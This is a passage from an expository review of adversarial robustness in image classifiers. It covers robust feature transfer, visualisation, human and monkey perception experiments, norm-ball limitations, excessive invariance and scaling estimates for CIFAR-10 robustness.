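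Robust training can improve the features a network brings to a new task, but it also lowers clean accuracy, which tends to hurt transfer. When Salman and colleagues held the radius at 3 and varied the architecture, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also transferred better to CIFAR-10. Training methods that recover clean accuracy at a given radius should therefore improve transfer too. Robust features also transferred better than features from networks trained on stylised images to ignore texture, so priors that make a network less dependent on surface patterns are not all equally useful.

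Robustness can transfer to new tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that networks more vulnerable on ImageNet were generally also more vulnerable after linear transfer. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a version of this for simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input. After adversarial pretraining on a family of artificial tasks, a sufficiently deep network approaches the lowest possible robust error on unseen tasks from that family, with no further adversarial training. The proof also shows that clean accuracy can suffer even with unlimited data.

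Adding robustness only during fine-tuning is riskier. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned standard pretrained networks on new tasks, with perturbation radii from 1/255 to 9/255. In extreme cases, clean accuracy fell below 5%. The drop in accuracy depended on the pretrained network, but even more on the task. As a remedy, the paper proposes varying the radius on a schedule during training.

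### Putting the constraint in the search

Before robust networks, researchers tried to get recognisable visualisations by constraining the search. They shifted or rotated the image at random between steps, smoothed the gradients, or allowed only images from a generator. Engstrom and colleagues object that such constraints make it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the constraint. The constraints may also suppress patterns that the network uses. In their comparison, constrained visualisations of a standard network, VGG16, still looked less recognisable than unconstrained ones of a robust network.

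Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get much better pictures from standard CLIP networks, without any robust training. They write the image as a sum of components P_r, each a picture of r by r pixels enlarged to full size, with r running from 1 to 224:

$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

The tanh function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The search changes all components at once to bring the image's embedding close to that of a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". At each of its 100 steps, it averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each shifted by up to 56 pixels and with random noise added.

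Fort and Whitaker have no complete theory of why this works, but a simple calculation suggests part of the reason. If the gradient at each pixel in a 16 by 16 block is a shared value of 0.1 plus a random part of +1 or −1, the random part dominates at every pixel in an ordinary search. A coarse component moves the whole block together, so its gradient is the sum over all 256 pixels. The shared part adds up to 25.6, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave about 16. Coarse components therefore favour large, coherent shapes. The shifts and noise work against fine patterns that raise the score only in one exact position.

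In their comparison, directly changing the pixels produced noise. Adding random shifts, noise and several CLIP networks produced some structure, but only the full method produced natural-looking images. Given a photograph's 512-number embedding, the full method could approximately reconstruct its subject, layout and colours. The evidence is again mainly pictures, and their quality varied between runs. Some CLIP networks worked badly for no obvious reason.

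These pictures show that a network can learn features from which recognisable images can be built without robust training. Nothing in the search describes a volcano, so the volcano must come from CLIP. The sum over resolutions and the noisy copies, however, encourage smoothness whatever the network has learned. Fort and Whitaker also found that optimising CLIP's score tended to produce images with the caption written in them, and they discouraged this by steering the search away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". The pictures look better as a result, but they hide how strongly written words affect CLIP's score, which is the problem Engstrom and colleagues describe.

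Constraining the search also leaves the network unchanged, so CLIP still gives high scores to noise and can still misclassify a photograph after a small change. Robust training changes which images the network scores highly, so an unconstrained search produces recognisable pictures and an attacker has to make larger changes. Constraining the search is enough for someone who only wants pictures from a network, but there is still reason to put the constraint in training if the aim is to make the network's decisions depend on recognisable features or to see everything it responds to.

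The two approaches haven't been compared fairly, because CLIP was trained on far more varied data than an ImageNet classifier. A better experiment would run both searches on a standard and a robust version of the same network and ask people who don't know which is which to identify the results.

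## Comparing robust networks with human perception

The evidence that robust networks see as people do is more mixed in controlled experiments with people and monkeys than in pictures of the networks' features. A network could resemble human perception by ignoring the same differences between images, responding to the same small changes, or placing category boundaries in the same places. The evidence that robust networks match people is fairly good for small changes and poor for category boundaries.

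### Images that a network treats as the same

Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they look identical but have different mixtures of wavelengths. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to networks. A model metamer of a photograph is a different image that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network. If the network is invariant only to changes that human perception is also invariant to, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object.

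The search works much like Engstrom and colleagues' matching of representations. It starts from noise and takes 24,000 gradient steps. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and the two images' activations matched much better than those of randomly paired images. They used 400 photographs from 16 categories. In each experiment, about 20 people saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6% of the time.

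People's recognition of metamers from ten standard networks fell from stage to stage and was close to guessing by the last. Metamers from networks trained without labels, or on images with altered textures, were no easier to recognise. Adversarial training made late-stage metamers much easier to recognise, but random changes of the same size during training did not. In the comparisons with standard training, the type of training accounted for more than 85% of the variation left after setting other factors aside. People still recognised the late-stage metamers of every robust network less well than photographs.

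Feather and colleagues also added a smoothness constraint to the search on a standard AlexNet. This made the metamers more recognisable, but less so than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet. The comparison is close to a fair test of whether to put the constraint in the search or in the training, although the smoothness constraint was older and simpler than Fort and Whitaker's method.

A network's robustness doesn't predict how recognisable its metamers are to people. Across 26 networks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.73, but most of that came from the gap between standard and robust networks. Among 25 adversarially trained networks it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers.

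This may be because adversarial training enlarges the set of images that a network calls "dog" to include slightly altered photographs of dogs, but nothing in the training objective removes noise that no person would call a dog. The metamer test checks for this error of classifying noise as a dog.

Many of these errors are specific to the network that makes them. Other networks, like people, usually failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, but they did better on those from robust networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of the peculiarities of individual networks. People and other networks agreed closely enough that a designer could use a group of networks as a cheap first check before recruiting participants.

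In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2023), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues used an easier test. They generated images by the same kind of search and asked participants whether each one looked more like the photograph or the random starting image. In a second task, participants matched the generated images to three photographs, where guessing would give 33% accuracy.

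| Dataset and network | Chose the photograph | Matched correctly among three |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, l2 radius 3 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 0.2% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, l2 radius 1 | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard VGG16 | 0.2% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, l2 radius 1 | 38.8% | 55.4% |

These scores are higher than the metamer results would suggest because an image only has to look more like the photograph than like noise. The robust ResNet-50 still scored 97.1% when the three photographs were similar, so its images preserve a good deal of detail. The architecture also matters a lot. VGG16's robust accuracy was 48.4%, close to the ResNet-18's 50.9%, but people mostly thought its images looked like the noise.

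Nanda and colleagues also searched for the least favourable images by adding a term that pushes the result away from the photograph according to LPIPS, a network-based measure of visual similarity. They scored the results with LPIPS instead of people. The robust ImageNet ResNet-50's score fell from 51% to 14%, and a robust ResNet-18's fell from 42% to 0.3%. Robust networks therefore seem to treat some very different-looking images as the same, though an ordinary search tends not to find them.

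The size of the drop is less certain. The search and the scoring used the same kind of measure, so LPIPS may be wrong on some images that a person would get right. LPIPS was also a stricter measure than human judgement to begin with, scoring the robust ResNet-50 at 54% in the first task, where people scored it at 99.5%. No participants judged the images from the adversarial search.

### Changes that affect networks and people

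If a robust network relies on features that people also use, a change to an image that alters the network's answer should tend to alter theirs. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They altered photographs of animals using PGD on a standard ResNet-50 and on three robust ones, trained at l2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories.

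In the main comparisons, the changes had l2 lengths of up to 30, ten times the usual training radius. A change of length 30 spread evenly over an image shifts every pixel value by about 20/255. A change of this length is visible, but it is much smaller than the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs. Random changes of this size don't stop people from recognising the object.

Image changes made with the standard network had almost no effect on people. With the network trained at radius 3, changes of l2 length 30 made people choose a different category about 90% of the time. Changes aimed at a particular category made people choose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same l2 limit, had no effect. The targeted changes also worked on pictures from the internet and social media (55%) and on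 pure noise (70%).

People were still less sensitive than networks, needing about twice as large a change as a second robust network trained in the same way. The network trained at radius 1 influenced people much less than the one trained at radius 3, and radius 10 brought no further improvement. Networks trained with an l-infinity ball were significantly worse than l2-trained ones at steering people towards a chosen category.

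The experiment also bears on the choice of radius. On ImageNet, an l2 ball of radius 30 contains changes that turn one animal into another for most viewers, so a network trained on it would have to learn many wrong labels. A designer who tested people only with random noise might miss these changes and conclude that the radius is safe.

Researchers have run similar experiments on monkeys, recording from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked 21 recording sites in a macaque. For a site with response r, they define sensitivity as

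$$\tilde s(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r(x)-r(x+\delta)\big|\Big],$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to unchanged images. The definition works equally well for a unit in a network.

Guo and colleagues could not compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they used a robust ResNet-50, trained at l2 radius 2, as a substitute. They fitted the network to predict the neural sites' responses and used PGD to perturb images so that the predictions changed. They then showed these images to the monkey and refitted the network to the new responses, repeating the process over six days. At radius 1, the perturbations' effect on the sites grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

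Units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, while units in networks trained at l2 radius 3 were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The attack on the brain relied on an imperfect substitute for it, so the sites' true sensitivity can only be higher than measured. An image change of average length 4 raised a site's response to its least preferred category to the level of its most preferred one. At length 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred categories.

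Each recording site covers only a few neurons, and recognition depends on many, so the result doesn't mean that the monkey saw something different. It does weaken one objection to robust networks as models of vision, that their individual units are still too easy to disturb.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control several neural sites at once. They again fitted a ResNet-50 trained at l2 radius 2, using about ten sites in each of three macaques. They searched for image changes that would shift the sites' activity in a chosen direction, such as raising activity at one site while leaving the others unchanged. The search limited predicted side effects. It set no fixed radius for the image change, but most changes were hard to see.

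The average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses, about two and a half times the size of the side effects. That average probably overstates the typical shift somewhat, because in three of the four experiments behind it, eight of the ten directions were the ones that the network predicted would work best. The network ranked the directions fairly well but overestimated the size of the effects.

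Part of the overestimate may come from fitting the network to the brain. When Gaziv and colleagues simulated a monkey using units from the same network, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was still five times lower than predicted. They also suggest that many states of this brain area may correspond to nearly the same percept, which would explain how a faint change can have a large effect on neurons, but they didn't test what the monkeys perceived.

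Neither monkey study measured how well a standard network could control the same sites. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report that a study published this year by Prince and colleagues found that robust networks gave stronger control than standard ones.

### Where people and networks draw category boundaries

Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust networks agree with people about which category an image belongs to. Accurate networks agree with people on most ordinary photographs, so such images provide little evidence about where the category boundaries lie. The researchers therefore made controversial stimuli, images that two networks confidently put in different categories. At least one of the two networks must then disagree with any given viewer.

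They chose four ImageNet classifiers trained against an l-infinity ball of radius 4/255. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), with AutoAttack accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3%. Instead of changing pixels, the search adjusted 130 numbers that control BigGAN, the image generator. For networks f and g with target categories A and B, it minimised

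$$-\ln f(A\mid x)-\ln g(B\mid x).$$

If both networks give their target a probability of 0.9, the sum is 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.1, it is 2.31, so the search has to find images for which both probabilities are high. The evolutionary search compared batches of candidate images without using gradients, so obfuscated gradients could not affect it.

The categories were eight ImageNet classes, including golden retriever, lion and race car. There were three images for each combination of 56 ordered category pairs and six network pairs, or 1,008 images in total. Sixty participants judged 168 images each, so every image received ten judgements. With no time limit, participants chose between the two target categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

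| Predictor of one participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One of the four networks, on images made to split it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four networks, on images made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on all images | 60.7% to 73.2%, mean 67.3% |
| Another participant, on all images | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other participants, on the images for each of the four networks | 85.0% to 86.8% |

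The near-50% scores are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem, because the experiment's design partly determines them. The two networks behind an image always favour different categories, so each response agrees with exactly one of them. The four scores must therefore average about 50%, however human-like the networks are. This constraint also applies to the images on which all ten people agreed, where the networks scored 45.3% to 54.5%, and to the responses that people called certain.

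No network stood out in Reznik and colleagues' comparison. When they simulated participants who shared one network's preferences, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on its own images. With human participants, none of the four networks came close to this, so none is a good model of how people categorise these images. A measure that also used prediction strength and participants' confidence showed a weak correspondence for the two convolutional networks only.

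The 17 further networks, from RobustBench, give a better estimate of the gap because they were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with individual participants 14 percentage points less often than participants agreed with each other. Their agreement exceeded the 50% expected by chance by a little over half as much as agreement between participants did. It was not significantly related to the networks' size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy.

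Even this comparison disadvantages the networks. The search chose images on which two robust networks disagreed, and weaknesses often carry over from one network to another. Nobody can run the same search against individual people, who might have weaknesses of their own. The 14-point gap therefore doesn't estimate disagreement on photographs. But ambiguity in the images can't explain the gap, because the participants judged the same images.

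Another limitation is that participants had to choose between two categories. They could not answer "neither" or name a third, so some of their agreement may only show which label was less wrong. However, they agreed most when they were certain, and the majority answer among the other participants then predicted 92.6% to 93.5% of responses. All the images came from one generator and involved only eight classes, and a different generator might expose other disagreements.

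The most important limitation for the idea of a prior on features is that all 21 networks came from work on l-infinity robustness. Gaziv and colleagues' 2023 experiment suggests that l2-trained networks might do better, but nobody has run this test on them. None of the 21 was a standard network, so the study also can't show whether robust training moved the boundaries closer to people's or further away.

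Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) compared standard and robust networks in *Controversial stimuli*, which introduced the method. They generated images by searching directly over pixels, starting from noise, and asked people to rate how likely each category was to be present. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones for nine models of MNIST digits. Sixty people, split into two groups that saw different images, did the same for seven models of CIFAR-10.

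On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings better than the standard ones did. A hybrid model, which learns both how probable an image is and its label, predicted the ratings best, but on the controversial images alone it wasn't significantly better than the robust networks. On MNIST, a model that learns to generate each digit did best, and the l2-trained network ranked fourth, ahead of the l-infinity-trained one. No model in either experiment predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

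Robust training seems to bring category judgements closer to people's, at least on small images. But when Golan and colleagues made images that two networks would classify differently, the images often showed nothing that people could recognise. A classifier has to choose one of its classes even when none is present, so such images are a somewhat unfair test of its boundaries. Reznik and colleagues used a generator to avoid this problem and still found a gap between networks and people.

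### How partial overlap explains the results

These findings are consistent with each other if robust networks share some features with people and also rely on others of their own. Suppose people tell dogs from cats by the score a + b, where a positive score means "dog". One robust network uses a + c and another uses a + d, so all three share the feature a.

An l2 attack on the first network changes a and c equally. If each rises by 1, the network's score rises by 2 and a person's by 1, so the change must be twice as large to have the same effect on the person. This happens to match the ratio in the 2023 experiment. A standard network might use a + 10c instead. An attack of the same length would then change mostly c and raise the person's score by only 0.14.

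Metamers of the first robust network match a and c but do not constrain b, so people recognise only some of them. A search can make the two robust networks disagree by raising c and lowering d. People's answers still depend on a + b, so people agree with each other but do not consistently agree with either network. A third robust network, with its own private feature, agrees with people more often than chance because it shares a with them. It also shares only a with the other networks, so it should agree with them about as often as it agrees with people. The 17 networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time and with participants 67.3% of the time.

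Real features don't separate as neatly as they do in this example, but it shows why steering people with a network isn't evidence that the network's boundaries match theirs. One shared feature is enough to steer people, but the boundaries match only if all the features and their weights agree.

Reznik and colleagues note that their generated images lie outside the small balls around photographs, where the adversarial objective does not directly constrain the decision boundaries. This is consistent with the lack of any clear relation between robust accuracy and agreement with people. They suggest training classifiers to also learn what images of each class look like, as the best-performing models in Golan and colleagues' experiments did. Nobody has yet tested on ImageNet whether this brings the boundaries closer to people's.

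## What a norm ball leaves out and what it wrongly includes

A norm ball around a photograph differs from the set of changes that would leave a person's label for it the same. It leaves out harmless changes that are large in the norm, such as those caused by a slight movement of the camera, so adversarial training does not constrain how the network responds to them. It can also include changes that turn the photograph into a picture of something else, and then training pushes the network towards a wrong answer.

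### Shifts and rotations

Moving a photograph one pixel to the left replaces each value with that of its right-hand neighbour. Suppose neighbouring values differ by 0.05 (root mean square), or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the shift has an l2 length of 0.05 × √150,528 = 19.4, over six times the usual l2 radius of 3. The shift would fit inside that ball only if neighbouring values differed by less than 0.0077, which is true of clear sky but few other scenes. The l-infinity ball of radius 4/255 excludes the shift if any pair of neighbours differs by more than 0.016, as happens at any visible edge.

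A network might still tolerate shifts that its training set left out. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, using rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. Three numbers describe such a change, so they could try a grid of 775 combinations on every test image. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every combination.

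| Dataset and training | Unchanged images | One random change | Worst of 775 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten changes | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten changes | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

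Training against an l-infinity ball made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and did harm on MNIST, where, under shifts alone, the standard network kept 89.8% accuracy and the robust one 34.1%. The standard CIFAR-10 network still fell to 6.6% when the images had a black border that kept everything in view, so pixels lost at the edge don't explain the failures. Convolution evidently provides only part of the shift tolerance it is supposed to build in, since shifts of up to three pixels lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network to 66.2%. The experiment included no l2-trained networks, so it didn't test whether they do better.

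Adding these changes to the perturbation set is difficult because PGD searches them badly. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while trying ten random changes and keeping the worst lowered it to 20.1%. The loss has many low peaks as the image rotates, whereas Mądry and colleagues found peaks of similar height inside the l-infinity ball. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained on the worst of ten random changes, which took about six times as long as standard training. Training with ordinary random rotations and shifts raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet by only 1.5 points.

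### Fog, contrast and the ImageNet images that look grey

Bad weather and poor cameras also change photographs in ways that people notice but disregard. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used a public set of artificial corruptions to compare a standard CIFAR-10 network with the one that Mądry and colleagues had trained against an l-infinity ball. The table averages accuracy over five levels of severity.

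| Corruption | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| All corruptions tested | 76.3% | 80.9% |

Robust training helped on average, but it greatly reduced accuracy under fog and low contrast. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks cited this result in their *Distill* comment on the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, writing that adversarial training lowers accuracy under fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Those figures are for the most severe loss of contrast, but Ford and colleagues list a similar fall for the most severe fog, from 76.6% to 44.2%. The error doesn't weaken Gilmer and Hendrycks's argument, since both drops exceed 30 points. About eight of those points probably reflect the robust network's lower clean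 accuracy, because the gap was already that wide under the mildest fog and the mildest loss of contrast.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the pattern by splitting images into waves of brightness, from coarse ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Noise contains more fine waves than photographs do, and blur removes fine waves, while fog and low contrast mostly affect coarse ones. Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to test images, each with an l2 length of 4. The standard network was sensitive to all but the coarsest waves. The robust network resisted fine waves far better but the coarsest slightly worse. When they added noise of length 8 made only of the coarsest waves, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the robust one.

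The shape of the ball may explain why. Photographs consist mostly of coarse waves. If a coarse pattern has strength 10 in a typical photograph and a fine pattern has strength 0.5, an l2 adversary with radius 1 can reverse the fine pattern but can change the coarse one by only a tenth. Robust training therefore makes the network depend more on the coarse pattern, the one that fog alters. This can't be the full explanation, because when Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of waves as fog, its accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

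They also trained and tested ImageNet networks on photographs filtered to leave only fine waves. These images look almost uniformly grey to a person, but the networks reached 50% accuracy on them. Networks that saw only coarse waves exceeded 30% on images that look like blobs of colour. A small change can erase the fine patterns, so a norm ball discourages a network from using them. It does much less to discourage the use of colour blobs, which are too large for a small change to remove, although people don't recognise objects by them either.

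Gilmer and Hendrycks concluded from such results that networks learn whatever superficial patterns predict the label, and fail when an attacker or a natural cause such as weather changes those patterns. They argued that adversarial training mostly replaces some superficial patterns with others, and that researchers should test networks on many kinds of change instead of concentrating on tiny ones.

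In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues fully agreed that norm-bounded changes are a very small part of what networks should withstand. They added that their subject was the mismatch between networks and people, and that any further family of useful but incomprehensible patterns would support their thesis. A larger perturbation set would expose more of these patterns and leave the network with better features.

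The reply reasonably defends their experiments, but the fog results count more against the prior than an incomplete perturbation set would, because they show that training on some harmless changes can make a network less tolerant of others. The same happened on MNIST when Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 to the digits. The network trained at l-infinity radius 0.3 scored 78.2%, against 96.9% for a standard network. About a third of such noise values exceed 0.3 in magnitude, so nearly every noisy digit lies outside the ball.

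### Why a larger ball doesn't solve the problem

Raising the l2 radius from 3 to 20 would include the one-pixel shift, but it would also include changes that replace the object in the photograph. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) replaces the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an l2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length is nearly invisible. The table adds a few other changes to a photograph of the usual ImageNet size, including the brightening and the network-guided changes from earlier sections.

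| Change | l2 length | Same label for a person? |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel shift, neighbours differing by 0.05 | 19 | Yes |
| Goldfinch replaced by a pineapple | 19 | No |
| Hermit crab replaced by a strawberry | 22 | No |
| One wave of brightness across the image | 24 | Yes |
| Change found with a robust network | 30 | Usually no |
| Every value raised by 0.1 | 39 | Yes |

When the changes are ordered by length, harmless and harmful ones alternate, so no cut-off in length separates them. The wave of length 24 comes from Yin and colleagues, who found that some waves of this kind lower ImageNet accuracy to below 10%, even though the picture remains easy to recognise.

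Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general argument. They call a distance aligned with human labels if, for every image x, all images with the same label as x are closer to it than any image with a different label. They also define the length of the smallest change that turns x into another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\delta\rVert:\ \text{a person assigns } x+\delta \text{ to a different class}\}.$$

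If the distance is not aligned at x, some image beyond ε*(x) still has the original label. For example, the pineapple version of the goldfinch photograph is 19 away, so ε*(x) is at most 19, but the version with every value raised by 0.1 is 39 away and still shows a goldfinch. At a radius below 19, training does not cover the brightened goldfinch, and the network may misclassify it. At a radius of 39 or more, a network that satisfies the objective must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. Between 19 and 39, the ball wrongly includes the pineapple and wrongly leaves out the brightened goldfinch.

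Choosing a better distance helps, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a fully aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given such a distance, one could store one labelled image of each class and give any new image the label of the closest stored image. This would never make a mistake, because the stored image of the correct class would always be the closest. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define an aligned distance as 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

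The theorem rules out a simple distance that perfectly separates harmless changes from harmful ones, but a designer doesn't need one. Alignment requires every dog photograph to be closer to every other dog photograph than to any cat photograph, whereas a useful perturbation set only has to contain many harmless changes and few harmful ones.

### Networks that ignore too much

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer but not a person's. In the opposite failure, a person's answer changes but the network's does not, as would happen if the network still answered "goldfinch" for the pineapple. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call this an invariance-based adversarial example and argue that robustness to ordinary adversarial examples can make it more common. In the extreme case, a classifier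 that gives every image the same label is useless, even though no change to an image can alter its answer.

A nearly perfect classifier can have the same weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues use points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates. It classifies almost every test point correctly. But if a point on the inner sphere is zero in one ignored coordinate, raising that coordinate to 0.83 moves the point to the outer sphere, since √(1² + 0.83²) ≈ 1.3, and the classifier's output doesn't change. Ordinary attacks find no errors on the inner sphere, so an evaluator who ran only those would miss this error.

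Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Most small changes then have no effect, so the classifier is very robust in the l-infinity norm. But this step can also make a "1" and a "4" identical, for example if the strokes that turn the 1 into a 4 have a brightness of 0.49, which a person can see clearly. The first layer of Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network acts as a set of brightness thresholds, so it is open to a similar problem.

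Tramèr and colleagues searched for such changes systematically. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program took training images of other classes, tried small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and picked the version closest to the digit. It then moved the digit towards that version as far as the l-infinity radius allowed. A second attack limited the number of changed pixels instead, and its successful examples changed 26 on average. One team member also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

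| Attack | Digits with a new human label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels changed | 55% |
| l-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

About a fifth of MNIST digits can become a different digit within a radius of 0.3, the standard setting for that dataset. This radius had seemed safe because the digits remain legible after an ordinary attack. The next table covers only the automatic attacks that changed the label people gave, and shows how often three networks agreed with the new label.

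| Attack | Standard network | Trained at l-infinity 0.3 | Trained at l2 radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| l-infinity 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| l-infinity 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

The robust networks did worse than the standard one on every attack. The 0% in the middle column is roughly what the training objective should produce. That network keeps the original label on 92% of digits when PGD attacks it at radius 0.3, and it also keeps the original label when the change has produced a new digit. Some of these percentages come from few images, because the attack at 0.3 succeeded on only about 20 digits. The trend is clearer in a larger series of networks, which agreed with people less often as the training radius rose. Even training at radii below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable than standard training did.

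A certificate doesn't help here, since it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same. One published network was proven to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST at l-infinity radius 0.4. Consistent with the proof, it gave the original label to 96% of the automatically altered digits, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it counted answers as correct that people would call mistakes.

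These networks still score about 99% on ordinary test digits, so they must rely on patterns that predict the label and survive large changes but that people don't use. Tramèr and colleagues call these patterns overly robust features. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps predict the digit 8. Suppose the true class is the sign of one feature, which is always 0.5 or −0.5, and a second feature, which is 1 or −1, matches the class in 95% of the training data. An l-infinity adversary with radius 0.99 can flip the sign of the first feature but not the second. Robust training then favours the second feature, even though a person would use only the first.

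In this example, the prior on features works against the designer because a ball favours patterns that are large in pixel terms, whatever they mean. At a small radius this mostly removes faint patterns that people ignore, but at a large one it begins to remove patterns they rely on. The result doesn't contradict the evidence that images with similar robust representations tend to look alike, because Tramèr and colleagues tested how small changes affected the network's final answer, not its full set of features. They also trained networks on digits that an attacker rotated and shifted before altering them within the ball. Those networks agreed with people more often, though still less often than the standard network when the radius was large.

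### How far CIFAR-10 robustness can go

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could demonstrate this conflict only on MNIST, because no network was robust enough on photographs for it to matter. They expected it to appear elsewhere as robustness improved. Bartoldson and colleagues found signs of it on CIFAR-10 in 2024, at the standard l-infinity radius of 8/255.

Their main aim was to predict how robustness grows with computing power. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images from generators of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the loss on attacked test images. For a hypothetical generator whose images match the real distribution perfectly, one formula is

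$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Both fractions shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but slowly. Halving the first takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. The cost of training is proportional to N × D, so halving the distance to the limit takes about 370 times as much computation.

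The formulas showed that earlier record networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation as the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point higher. A network with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million generated samples (300 million of them distinct), reached 73.71%, which RobustBench still ranks first.

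The constant 0.48 is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own networks:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

At L = 0.48 this gives 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips, or about 700 million times the compute used for their best network. These figures assume today's training methods, so better algorithms could change them.

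The plateau is an extrapolation and depends on the formula. An alternative formula, fitted to more of the runs, puts the plateau at a loss of 0.52, or 87% accuracy. With images of the quality that one of the best generators used produces, the first formula gives 0.56, or about 84%. These estimates also assume that the linear relation between loss and accuracy holds well beyond the networks used to fit it. It is therefore safer to conclude that accuracy levels off somewhere below 100% than that it levels off at 90%.

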